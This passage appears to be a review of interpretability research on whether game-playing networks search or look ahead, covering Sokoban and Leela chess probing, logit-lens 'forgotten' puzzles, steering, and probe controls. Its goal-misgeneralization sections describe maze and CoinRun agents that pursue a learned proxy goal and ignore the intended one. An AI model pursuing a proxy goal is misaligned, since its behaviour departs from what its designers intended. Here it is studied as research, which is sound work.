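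The agent can also fail to coordinate its plans for different boxes. In one level, it repeatedly pushed one box onto a target, removed it, and pushed a second box onto the same target. A procedure that evaluated complete solutions would rule out assigning both boxes to that target. Taufeeque and colleagues say that these coordination failures are rare.

Even an agent with an explicit model of its environment doesn't have to search the way a standard program does. Chung, Anokhin and Krueger's Thinker agent learns which moves to try out in its model instead of following a fixed tree-search procedure.

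### Comparing the two kinds of label

The main probes in these studies all use labels from the agent's behaviour. Taufeeque and colleagues also had A\* solutions, but used them to measure level difficulty, not to train probes. Their results therefore suggest where solver labels would have gone wrong, but do not measure how much those labels would have lowered a probe's score.

The most recent work on this agent does not fill the gap. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave AI research agents Bush and colleagues' question, the game and a trained network, but not the findings or web access. In a system called Station, the agents recovered an average of 8.33 of 11 findings. They were better at finding representations of future moves than at explaining how the network builds a plan, and they did not discover that the network builds it from both ends.

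This offers some support for the original probing results, but Chung also worked on the original study, and the AI models may have encountered its findings in their training data. Du and Chung were testing how well AI systems do research, not comparing labels. But they report that other AI systems, which recovered less than a fifth of the findings on average, seem to have chosen unsuitable things to probe for early on, and that this held back their later work.

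Taufeeque and colleagues have published their A\* solutions, so a researcher should be able to train the same kind of probe on the same activations, once to predict the solver's pushes and once to predict the agent's. The most useful levels would be those the agent solves by a suboptimal route. If the network represents only the agent's route, the probe for the solver's pushes should do badly on the squares where the two routes differ. If that probe does well there and beats a raw-position baseline, the network may have represented the better route without taking it.

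## What does a chess network compute when it plays the wrong move?

Unlike the Sokoban network, which carries its plan from one move to the next, the chess network inside Leela Chess Zero computes each move afresh. It assigns a probability to every legal move in a single pass, so any look-ahead has to happen within that pass. Jenner and colleagues studied this network without the search that Leela normally adds. It is a transformer with 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and it keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which move information between squares. For every ordered pair of squares (4,096 in all), each head computes a weight that sets how much information one square receives from the other.

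### Look-ahead in puzzles that the network solves

In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black must take it with a pawn, and White's rook then checkmates on h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the mate is the third move. If the network finds the knight sacrifice by looking ahead, it should represent the rook's move to h4 before anyone has moved.

The researchers wanted puzzles that a network could not easily solve from the look of the position. The weaker network that they used as a filter has only 390,000 parameters, and they discarded puzzles in which it gave more than 10% to any of the moves the player has to find. They also required Leela's network to give each of those moves at least 50%, and the weak network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was close to forced. This left the 22,500 or so puzzles mentioned earlier.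 (Later studies that reused the method give slightly different cut-offs for the weak network, 5% for the first move and 70% for the reply.)

They also used the weak network to choose the altered boards for activation patching. For each puzzle, they generated a few hundred variants by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept variants that spoiled the best move according to Leela's network but hardly changed the weak network's output. Patching from such a board targets information that affects the output of Leela's network but has little effect on the weak network's.

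In early layers, patching the square that differed between the two boards had the most effect. In the middle layers, the square where the third move lands became important, and patching it caused the average fall of 1.88 in log-odds described earlier. In the last layers, patching the square of the first move had the most effect. In the example, information about h4 would have to reach g6 at some point in the network.

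One attention head, head 12 of layer 12 (L12H12), seems to carry much of it. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 weights was the one from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log-odds of the best move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had much less effect. The pattern reversed in the minority of puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, so L12H12 may do something else there.

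Other heads seem to compute which moves a piece could make after a future move. Jenner and colleagues found that, of the network's 360 heads, 22 have weights that follow a knight's moves, 27 a bishop's and 29 a rook's. In puzzles longer than three moves, they blocked information from leaving the third move's square through the heads for the piece that would land there. This lowered the log-odds of the best first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

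The probe, which reaches 92% accuracy on the trained network and 15% on an untrained one, copies the structure of attention head L12H12. It compares the activations on the first move's square with those on each other square, and predicts that the third move will land on the square that fits best. The probe is simple and the three kinds of evidence agree, so there is a strong case that the network looks ahead in these puzzles.

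### What a set of solved puzzles can support

Jenner and colleagues dropped the puzzles that the network failed, because when the network fails a puzzle, the solver's line doesn't show which line the network considers. This filter has a drawback. Suppose that a network attempts 1,000 hard puzzles, with the following results.

| | Plays the winning move | Plays another move |
|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead finds the winning line | 500 | 200 |
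| Look-ahead does not find it | 50 | 250 |

A researcher who keeps only the solved puzzles sees only the left-hand column. Look-ahead found the winning line in 500 of those 550 puzzles (91%), so the researcher can say that the network usually looks ahead when it solves a hard puzzle. But the 91% would be the same if the 200 in the right-hand column were 0 or 2,000, so the researcher can't use it to tell how often the network plays what its look-ahead finds, which here is 500 times in 700 (71%). The 91% also doesn't show what happened when the network went wrong. In this example, look-ahead had found the winning line in 44% of the failures.

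Jenner and colleagues stay within these limits by claiming only that the network looks ahead in certain positions. They leave open how it combines look-ahead with simpler rules, and whether it compares several lines of play or follows only one.

### Longer lines and second choices

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined several lines of play and also looked for moves further ahead. To study the longer horizon, it used the earlier puzzles and 2,200 new ones with a best line of exactly seven moves. Good seven-move puzzles are scarce, so Cruz loosened the filter to include puzzles where the weak network gave the first move a probability of up to 20%.

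The evidence is weaker for moves further ahead. Patching the square of the fifth move had a noticeable effect in most groups of puzzles. The effect was strongest when the fourth move, the opponent's reply, landed on the square of the third, as when a sacrificed piece is captured. It was weakest when the fifth move landed on the square of the fourth, as in a recapture. The third move showed the same ordering, which suggests that the network uses similar mechanisms at different distances. The seventh move seems to be near the limit, since patching its square had a small effect and a probe for it did only slightly better on the trained network than on a random one. Probes could also find the opponent's moves, although patching their squares had no strong direct effect in any group.

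To study competing lines, Cruz needed positions in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. After either move, the network had to give at least 70% to one reply, and then at least 70% to one third move. One of the two lines had to be the puzzle's solution, neither could start or end on the other's squares, and the solution could not be a checkmate. Of about 4 million puzzles, 609 qualified.

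In these puzzles, disrupting the square of the alternative first move consistently raised the odds of the main one. Disrupting the square of the alternative *third* move often did too, as one would expect if the network evaluates each first move partly by what it leads to. But the samples are small (36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles in the four groups for which Cruz shows patching results), and the effects vary between groups.

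The design also shows how to avoid the problem that led Jenner and colleagues to drop failed puzzles. Cruz took the alternative line from the network's own predictions, one position at a time, so the line did not have to be correct by a solver's standard. Since each puzzle has only one winning move, the alternative is normally a mistake by that standard. Labels from a solver would have covered only one of the two lines, and every trace of the other would have counted as a failure.

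Cruz also noticed that in some puzzles whose solution ended in checkmate, the head L12H12 attended mainly to the squares of the solution even though the network chose a different first move. In one position composed by hand, White had two ways to mate in two, and the network chose neither, but the head still attended weakly to the squares of both. These few cases suggested that the network could trace a winning line and then not play it.

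### Reading a move from every layer

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025, revised 2026) searched systematically for such cases in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They used the logit lens, which shows the move the network would play if it stopped after a given layer. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to the activations it receives. To read layer 6, for example, the researchers zeroed the additions from layers 7 to 14 and passed the resulting activations to the network's usual output stage. Leela's network also rescales its activations after each addition, and they kept those rescaling steps because the output stage depends on them.

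This readout involves no training. Researchers sometimes train a readout to predict the final output from an earlier layer, but that training would hide the disagreements between layers that matter here.

The readings from one solved puzzle show how much can change. The winning move is a knight sacrifice on g3 that gives check and leads to mate.

| Layer | Move with the highest probability | Its probability | Probability of the knight sacrifice |
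|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Queen takes on d2 | 26% | 8% |
| 6 | Knight to g3 | 27% | 27% |
| 9 | Queen to g1, check | 49% | 19% |
| 12 | Rook to h6 | 52% | 28% |
| 13 | Knight to g3 | 49% | 49% |
| 14 (output) | Knight to g3 | 88% | 88% |

To check that the readings were meaningful, Sandmann and colleagues had them play chess against one another. The ratings were 993 for layer 5, 1,082 for layer 10, 1,670 for layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network. Play improved with depth, so the readings are not noise. But the readings from most layers are the choices of a weak player, who can pick a winning move for poor reasons.

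### Solutions that the network finds and drops

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the winning first move has the highest probability at some earlier layer but not in the output. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved, after applying the earlier filters, including the weak network, to both sets. Forgotten puzzles make up 27% of the two sets combined. The effect also appeared in several other Leela networks.

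In 87.3% of the puzzles with forgotten solutions, the winning line involves a sacrifice. The first move of the solution is a check in 76.9% and a capture in 77.9%. The network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3% of the puzzles. Of the winning lines, 45.6% end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

The winning move can rank first at one layer by chance. If each of the 14 layers before the output had an independent 5% chance of ranking it first, it would rank first at least once in 51% of puzzles. Real layers are far from independent, but a lead that appears once in the middle and then disappears is weak evidence that the network found a solution. The evidence is stronger when the lead lasts. The winning move was still first at layer 13 in 3,781 forgotten puzzles (44%). Layer 14 has an attention step followed by a feed-forward step, which processes each square separately.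 The winning move was first after the attention step in 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, and in those the feed-forward step, the last in the network, moved it out of first place.

Some of these reversals were narrow. In one puzzle, the probability of a queen sacrifice on b1 fell from 57% at layer 13 to 36.0% in the output, while that of a quiet pawn move to b5 rose from 9% to 36.1%, just enough to make it the top move. On average, the winning move in a forgotten puzzle keeps a probability of 16.9%, so the network usually ranks the solution lower without reducing its probability to near zero.

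Forgotten puzzles are also only part of the network's failures. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it failed about 1,140. The results of the steering experiment described below imply that roughly 450 of those failures were forgotten puzzles and that no layer had the solution to the other 690 or so.

### Testing for look-ahead behind a wrong move

Sandmann and colleagues then repeated the three tests for look-ahead on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the square of the third move again had an unusually large effect in the middle and later layers. Setting the single weight in L12H12 to zero lowered the log-odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and in 61.6% of puzzles it had more effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero. The probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

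So a researcher who took every wrong move as a failure of look-ahead would have missed look-ahead that was present in many of these puzzles. Dropping failed puzzles was a sound precaution, but the solver's line is often present in the network even when it plays the wrong move.

The probe may score lower on the forgotten puzzles simply because their third moves are harder to guess, since probes on a random network also did worse on them. The lower score therefore does not by itself show that the network looks ahead less well when it goes wrong. The probe also needs the square of the first move as its starting point. Researchers can take that square from the network's output when it solves a puzzle, but they had to supply it from the solution for the forgotten puzzles. The 79% therefore shows that the activations identify the follow-up to a given first move, but it is weaker evidence about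 whether the network had singled out that first move.

The causal effects were also somewhat smaller. The researchers attributed this to the winning move's lower starting probability, but the choice of altered boards probably contributed to the patching result. In solved puzzles, the winning move started at 50% or more and had to fall below 10% on the altered board, a drop of at least 2.2 in log-odds. In forgotten puzzles, a drop of 1.0 was enough. Patching copies activations from the altered board, so a milder alteration should produce a smaller effect even if the look-ahead is equally strong.

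Sandmann and colleagues tested how often look-ahead produces the solution that the network drops. They first counted look-ahead as present when patching the third move's square lowered the log-odds further than 95% of patches to random squares did. By this test it was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for patching. Look-ahead can be present without being necessary, since a move can have other things in its favour, such as being a check. They therefore took the 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the winning move still ranked first at layer 13, and cut connections to see whether the move stayed first.

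| Weights set to zero | Winning move loses first place at layer 13 |
|---|---|
| The look-ahead weight in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| The other 4,095 weights in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| The look-ahead weights in L12H12 and a second head | 44.4% |
| The most active other weight in each of the two heads | 7.5% |

The look-ahead weights clearly matter more than the controls, but in more than half of the puzzles the winning move stayed first with both look-ahead weights cut. The information may have travelled by another route, so the researchers treat these figures as lower bounds. In some of the puzzles, though, a simpler preference for checks and captures may have been enough to put the move first. When look-ahead was not required to be present, cutting both weights dislodged the winning move in 32.2% of the 3,781 puzzles, or about 1,200, compared with 8.4% for the control. The best evidence that the network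 computed an answer by looking ahead and then overrode it thus covers about 14% of the forgotten set, though the true share could be much higher.

The network also makes a separate estimate of who will win. At the start of a forgotten puzzle, it gives the player on average a 21.6% chance of winning and a 36.3% chance of losing. In solved puzzles, the chance of winning averages 63.0%. The estimate rises to 75.6% only when the researchers play the winning move and run the network again on the new position. So the network represents the moves of the winning line but doesn't evaluate the position as won. A researcher who probed for the solver's third move would often conclude that the network had found the solution, even though comparing its win estimate with the solver's value would suggest that it had not.

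One of the filters could also mislead. The researchers required the network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50%, and took this as a sign that it understands the winning continuation. But they measured each probability after the earlier moves had been played. A network can find the rook's mate once the knight has gone without having computed it in advance.

### A working circuit and a different move

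Patching, ablation and probing verify the look-ahead circuit in the forgotten puzzles just as they do in solved ones, but in the forgotten puzzles the network plays a different move. A researcher who had studied only solved puzzles could wrongly conclude from these tests that the circuit decides the network's move.

An intervention can have a large effect on a move's log-odds without changing which move the network plays. In one forgotten mate in two, setting the L12H12 weight to zero reduced the winning move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, a fall of about 1.8 in log-odds. That is almost as large as the average effect that Jenner and colleagues found when they patched the third move's square, which could take a favoured move from 50% to 13%. A drop from 50% to 13% can change the network's choice, but in the forgotten mate the network was going to play a different move anyway. An effect on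 the log-odds shows that a component contributes to a move's score, but showing that it decides the move requires counting how often the chosen move changes.

### Steering away from safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safety overrides the solution, because the network tends to replace sacrifices with quiet moves. Most sacrifices lose, so such a preference would help the network in ordinary games but hurt it in puzzles, where the sacrifice works.

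They measured the preference with Stockfish 8, a version of the engine from 2016 that still scored positions with formulas written by people. These include separate scores for the safety of each king and for each side's threats against the other's pieces. For a score c and the reading from layer ℓ, the preference is

Δc(ℓ) = sum over legal moves m of [ π(m) · (c after m − c before m) ]

where π(m) is the probability that the reading gives to the move. Suppose that a sacrifice raises the score for the player's threats by 30 and a quiet move lowers it by 5. A reading that gives them 80% and 20% has a preference of 23, and one that gives them 20% and 80% has a preference of 2. Over 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers leaned towards attack. The later layers gave more weight to the player's own king and to reducing the opponent's threats.

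This trend is only a correlation, so they tried to reverse it by steering. For each score and layer, they found the small change in the activations that would most alter the full network's preference, averaged it over ordinary positions, and added the average to the activations on every square. The best setting acted on layer 13 and made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. They chose it on the general set of 10,000 puzzles, where it raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.5%. They then removed the few forgotten puzzles that were also in the general set and applied the same setting to the remaining 8,595, of which it recovered 71.7%.

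That is a large effect from one crude change, and several checks support the explanation. Steering along fifty random directions did much worse. When the researchers used half of the puzzles to choose the score, layer and strength, and tested the choice on the other half, the chosen score was safety-related in all 200 random splits. Steering in layer 2 also helped, and about three quarters of its benefit to the recovered puzzles arose only in the final layer, which fits the idea that steering weakens a late override.

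On the general set, steering solved 519 puzzles that the network had missed and lost 129 that it had solved. It recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. These percentages imply that about 280 of the 519 gains were forgotten puzzles and about 240, nearly half, were puzzles with no earlier answer to restore. Steering seems to make the network play more boldly in general, which helps on puzzles.

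The recovery rate was still almost twice as high for forgotten puzzles. An override would explain that, but so would a higher starting probability for the winning move. If that probability is already 17% or more, modest steering can make the move rank first, whatever had kept it lower. A fairer comparison would match forgotten and never-solved puzzles by the winning move's probability in the output and then steer both. If the forgotten puzzles still recovered more often, the difference would be harder to explain without an override.

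The meaning of "safety" is also uncertain. The four safety scores are human formulas that look only one move ahead, and the researchers chose which scores to call safety-related. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles the winning first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so the steering might simply favour such moves. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by measuring how well each score separates these moves from the alternatives. Scores that separated them better tended to steer better, but three of the four safety scores steered better than this relation predicted. The fourth, for the safety of the player's own king, steered only slightly better than predicted. A preference for safe moves is therefore a plausible cause of many overrides, but the researchers have not identified the parts of the network that carry it out, and they ran the causal tests on only one network.

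### Whether training asked for the wrong move

A network trained to imitate a search might play the wrong move because the search would have recommended it. The solver's label would then differ from the network's training target, and the forgotten puzzles would not be failures of the network. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on each puzzle and calculated the target the network would have received.

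The target gave the winning move 93.1% of the weight on average and ranked it first in 99.4% of the puzzles. In 77.5% of the puzzles, the reading from layer 13 was closer to the target than the final output. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the solution. They probably never did, and the network seems to have applied a pattern it learned from more ordinary positions. The result also removes a possible objection to the solver's labels, because the solver and the training target nearly always agree in these puzzles.

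The full Leela program can still find the winning move, because its search reaches the position after the sacrifice and the network evaluates that position well. As the tablebase comparisons showed, either the program's move or the network's move can be the better one. In forgotten puzzles, the search takes longer to find the solution with the output's move probabilities than with those from layer 13, but in solved puzzles the output's probabilities help. The last layer improves play overall. The full network is rated about 600 points above layer 13, which corresponds to an expected score of about 97% in games between them. The late shift away from some winning sacrifices may be a side effect of computation that improves most of the network's other moves.

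## How can a heuristic pass for search?

The chess network sometimes looks ahead to a winning move and then plays another, so a researcher who judges it only by its moves can miss the lookahead. A researcher can also make the opposite mistake and credit an agent with looking ahead when it found a good move in a simpler way. A heuristic and a search may choose the same moves in all the test positions. The probe may compute the answer itself, and the researcher may then attribute that answer to the agent. Or the features the agent uses to choose its present move may also happen to predict its later moves.

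### Agreement that comes from the test positions

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on thousands of mazes with the cheese always in the top right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the agent found its way to the corner and ignored the cheese. A solver for the shortest route to the cheese would have given the same moves as this agent in every training maze, and in every test maze made the same way.

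Moving the cheese doesn't remove all of this agreement. These mazes have no loops, so the agent has one route to the cheese and one to the corner, and the two usually share their first steps. Suppose the cheese is 40 steps away and the routes split after 30. An agent that always heads for the corner would pick the best move on 30 of the 40 squares along the route to the cheese, so a researcher who sampled those squares would find 75% agreement with the solver.

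Mini and colleagues avoided this problem by examining the agent's choice at the decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Their agent was trained with the cheese anywhere in the 5×5 region at the top right. In about 5,000 mazes, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so neither "always go to the cheese" nor "always go to the corner" describes it. Using three distances measured in each maze, they could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese helped to predict the agent's choice even after they accounted for the number of steps. That distance should not affect a program that searches for a route and has already counted the steps, so the agent seems to be drawn to cheese that looks close.

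More varied training makes such shortcuts less useful, but no fixed amount of variety eliminates them. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region at the top right and made the region larger for each new agent. The agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they still relied on location until the region was quite large. Much less variety was enough in CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. An agent that had only seen coins at the right-hand end ran past coins placed earlier in the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins in the last 20% of the level collected them anywhere.

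A single agent can also learn more than one shortcut. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the part of the network that chooses moves had learned to go right, while the part that estimates future reward had learned to assign high value to a location. A researcher who studied only the value estimates would therefore misunderstand how the agent chooses its moves.

### Answers that the probe works out

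A large enough probe can predict good moves from the activations of an agent that never looks for them. Ruoss and colleagues' chess networks reached grandmaster level by learning to predict Stockfish's evaluations from the position alone. If a layer of some other agent encodes the whole position, a probe of similar size could learn to do the same from that layer, even if the agent plays at random.

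Memorising is one way a probe can do the task itself, and control tasks, the random-label checks described earlier, measure it. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* defines a probe's selectivity as the gap between its scores on real and random labels. It tested probes that identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
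|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real task but far better at memorising. Dropout is a popular way to restrain a probe by randomly switching off some of its inputs and units during training. It did not reliably improve selectivity, but shrinking the hidden layer did.

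For games, high selectivity is not enough, because a probe can compute the best move without memorising anything. In the room of nine squares, the agent and the goal can be arranged in 72 ways, and a linear probe on their coordinates matches the sideways-first solver in all of them, as shown earlier. If the researcher assigned a random move to each arrangement, the same probe would get many of them wrong, because no simple rule connects the coordinates to the random moves. The probe would therefore be highly selective even though it computed the best move from the coordinates alone, which only a raw-input baseline would reveal.

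Researchers have also questioned control tasks in their original setting. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels can create a trivial task that does not resemble language, since the best model for it only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, about 20 points below its score on real labels. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether success on random labels always comes from the probe alone.

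A newer kind of control is easier to adapt to games. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state (a set of activations) from a language model's written reasoning would succeed. Hidden states from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only how early a state came. As a control, the researchers shuffled the real labels among states from the same point in the reasoning, which keeps the link between position and success but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes examined in the main text did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

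A researcher could group positions by the move a suspected heuristic gives and shuffle the solver's labels within each group. If the heuristic and the solver agree 95% of the time, a probe that reads only the heuristic's move will score 95% on both the real and the shuffled labels. A probe that reads the solver's move can score higher on the real labels, but by at most about five points, so this control needs a large test set.

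Even information that the agent computes for itself may matter little to its play. Pálsson and Björnsson measured each concept's importance by retraining Stockfish's network without it, and compared the results with probe accuracy. Across six concepts, the correlation was between 0.68 and 0.73, depending on the probe type. They call this moderate, but with only six concepts, a correlation of 0.69 is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.96.

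The correlation rose to between 0.83 and 0.92 when computed using the drop in the probe's accuracy after the network was retrained without examples of the concept. This suggests it is more informative to ask whether a network has learned more about a concept than it would have without examples of it. However, this comparison requires retraining the network for each concept, and removing positions that show one concept may also remove examples of other concepts that tend to occur with it.

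### Features that predict later moves

A probe can predict an agent's future moves even if the agent never considers them. The right-first agent on the open 4×4 grid never looks ahead, but its next two moves are the same on 10 of the 13 squares (77%) where it has at least two moves left. A probe that reads only the agent's next move would therefore also predict the second move on 77% of these squares. It would predict the third move on 5 of the 10 squares with at least three moves left. A researcher might mistake these scores for evidence of a plan that gets less certain further ahead.

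Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, studied the same ambiguity in language models. When a transformer predicts a token, it can use activations from earlier tokens, which often contain information about what comes later. Wu and colleagues distinguish two explanations for this. In pre-caching, the network computes something for later use that doesn't help with the present token. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the network computes only what helps with the present token, and the same features turn out to be useful later.

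The experiment to tell them apart compares ordinary training with myopic training. Ordinary training adjusts the computation at each token to improve the prediction at that token and at later ones. Myopic training blocks the part of the learning signal that runs from later predictions back to earlier activations. A myopic network can still use whatever it computed earlier, but training never rewards it for preparing for later predictions. If it does about as well as an ordinary network, breadcrumbs are enough to explain the ordinary network's performance.

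The first test used a task that strongly favours preparation. At each step, the network receives a random number x. Usually it only has to repeat x, but with probability p it must output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. A two-layer network can compute each sine when the number arrives and add them up later, but it struggles to compute all ten at once. The ordinary network learned to prepare. A probe found sin(10x) in its first layer as each number arrived, although the value had no use yet. This happened even when p was 0.01 and 90% of the prepared values were never needed. At that probability, the ordinary network's error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for always answering zero.

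On ordinary text, the difference was much smaller. GPT-2, a small language model, had an average prediction error of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier tokens had an error of 5.33. The myopic model therefore got about 94% of the benefit of the earlier text without preparing anything for later tokens. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of small language models' apparent ability to anticipate later tokens. When they further trained Pythia models with between 14 million and 2.8 billion parameters, both normally and myopically, they found that pre-caching mattered more in the larger models.

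*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examines another explanation, circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every token, so a feature useful at some tokens will also appear at others where it has no use. To remove this effect, the researchers gave the network one set of weights up to a chosen token and another after it. When they combined this with myopic training, nothing after the chosen token could influence what the network learned to compute before it. Circuit sharing may also matter in games. The Sokoban network applies the same kernels at every square, so a feature that helps the agent on some squares could appear on others where it doesn't affect the agent's choice.

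Other work suggests that networks prepare further ahead on some tasks than on others. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compressed a model's activations into a short code and measured how much information the code contained about each later token. The information fell steadily with distance in a task based on a formal grammar, but remained comparatively high for later tokens in a task called PF-Long. This measure does not distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, since both leave information about the future in the activations. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) changed the network's design so that the learning signal from later predictions goes to a particular stream of activations, and reports that the trained model relied on what it stored there.

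The chess network described earlier keeps nothing from one move to the next, so it cannot prepare activations for later moves. If it represents a later move, either that representation helps it choose the current move, which is look-ahead, or the same features happen to predict both moves. A probe cannot distinguish these cases, so Jenner and colleagues' interventions are stronger evidence of look-ahead than their probe's accuracy. The Sokoban network carries activations forward, so it could learn to prepare them for later moves. To test this, a researcher could retrain it with the learning signal blocked between moves and measure how much worse it plays.

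### Networks that run on many local rules

Some networks seem to get nearly everything right by combining many narrow rules. The best-known example in games is a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters that learned to predict legal moves in Othello from records of random games. It received only the list of moves so far, but linear probes could recover the whole board from its activations, and editing this board representation changed which moves it predicted. The reference here is a program that checks whether moves are legal, not whether they are good. The network's top prediction is illegal only about once in 10,000 positions.

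Researchers who examined the network's neurons found little sign of one general procedure. For example, when a player has just moved to A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty, one rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the opponent of the player about to move. This is often right, and later layers correct the mistakes. Other neurons detect specific arrangements of pieces that make a specific move legal. The researchers thought the network most likely relies on a bag of independent heuristics, although they couldn't rule out a single algorithm working alongside them.

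Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about arithmetic in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They traced language models' answers to a small set of neurons. Each neuron responds to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and makes answers that fit the pattern more likely. Together, these neurons explain most of the models' accuracy, although none of them computes the sum.

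*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang et al., 2025) instead examines what networks carry over when they learn a new task. Networks that had learned to predict the orbits of planets did not apply Newton's laws when trained further on related physics problems. They behaved as if they had learned rules that worked only for the original task. Transfer could also help distinguish heuristics from search in games. An agent that has learned to search for routes to cheese should need little further training to find routes to another object, whereas one that has learned to go to a corner should need more.

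However, a large set of local rules can carry out an algorithm. An ordinary program might check whether an Othello move is legal by looping over the eight directions and following each line of pieces. A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can run in sequence, so it has to make many of these checks at the same time, in different neurons. Someone who saw only the neurons might mistake a systematic procedure for a collection of unrelated rules. Circuit complexity, the branch of computer science that studies fixed networks of simple operations, distinguishes the two by uniformity. A family of circuits is uniform if one program can generate the right circuit for every input size.

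Othello's rules allow a rough test of this kind. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's own. This one short rule generates all the patterns the network needs. Counting every square, direction and length of line, there are 1,036, with 672 along rows and columns and 364 along diagonals. If the network had learned the rule in parallel form, it should detect all of them about equally well. The researchers found neurons in three of the later layers that detect 75.2% of the patterns almost perfectly, or 90.6% by a looser standard. This is far more complete than a haphazard collection would be, but it leaves gaps that other layers or combinations of neurons may fill.

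The Sokoban network is a clearer case, because the local rules in its kernels together build whole routes and abandon dead ends. A heuristic, as used here, picks a move without working out what follows. Local rules need not be heuristics in this sense, so finding many of them doesn't settle whether an agent searches.

### Positions where the explanations disagree

In a discriminating position, two explanations of the agent predict different moves or different activations. Suppose a heuristic picks the solver's move in 950 of 1,000 positions, each with a single best move. The other 50 are discriminating. The table shows how three probes would score against the solver's labels.

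| What the probe reads | 950 positions where the rules agree | 50 discriminating positions | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heuristic's move, perfectly | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| The solver's move, with one error in 20 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| The solver's move in half of the 50, otherwise the heuristic's | 100% | 50% | 97.5% |

The first two probes have the same overall score, although one of them has found only the heuristic. An overall score above 95% does guarantee some correct answers on the 50 positions where the heuristic and search disagree. A probe that scores 97% has 970 correct answers, and at most 950 of them can come from positions where the two agree, so at least 20 must come from the other 50. In general, if the overall accuracy is A and the agreement rate is r, the accuracy on the discriminating positions is at least (A − r)/(1 − r).

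A researcher should also record how often the probe predicts the heuristic's move in the 50 positions. A probe that always predicts the heuristic's move and one that predicts neither move both score 0%, but only the first result is evidence that the activations contain the heuristic.

If the researcher can write the heuristic as a program, the simplest way to find positions that distinguish it from search is to run it and the solver on a large collection and keep the positions where their moves differ. If several moves tie for best, the heuristic's move must differ from all of them. If the researcher has no specific heuristic in mind, a weaker network can serve instead. Jenner and colleagues used one to select their puzzles.

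When such positions are rare, it may be easier to build them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) recreated the cheese mazes, but used the top-left corner, and generated new mazes by editing existing ones. Some edits leave the cheese in place, so a maze with cheese in the corner still cannot distinguish the goal of reaching the cheese from the goal of reaching the corner. Other edits move the cheese to a random square, which is usually not the corner. The researcher then has to check that the agent can still reach the cheese and that the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge.

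An edited position may also confuse the agent because it is unfamiliar. Langosco and colleagues distinguish an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal from one that gets stuck or dies. A researcher could separate unfamiliarity from reliance on the corner by adding mazes where the cheese is in an equally unusual place but on the way to the corner. An agent that follows the corner rule should do well in these mazes, while one confused by the new location should not.

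Discriminating positions distinguish only between the explanations that the researcher compares. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it was following colour more than shape. Testing it on mazes with a yellow line in different places would not have revealed this, however many they used.

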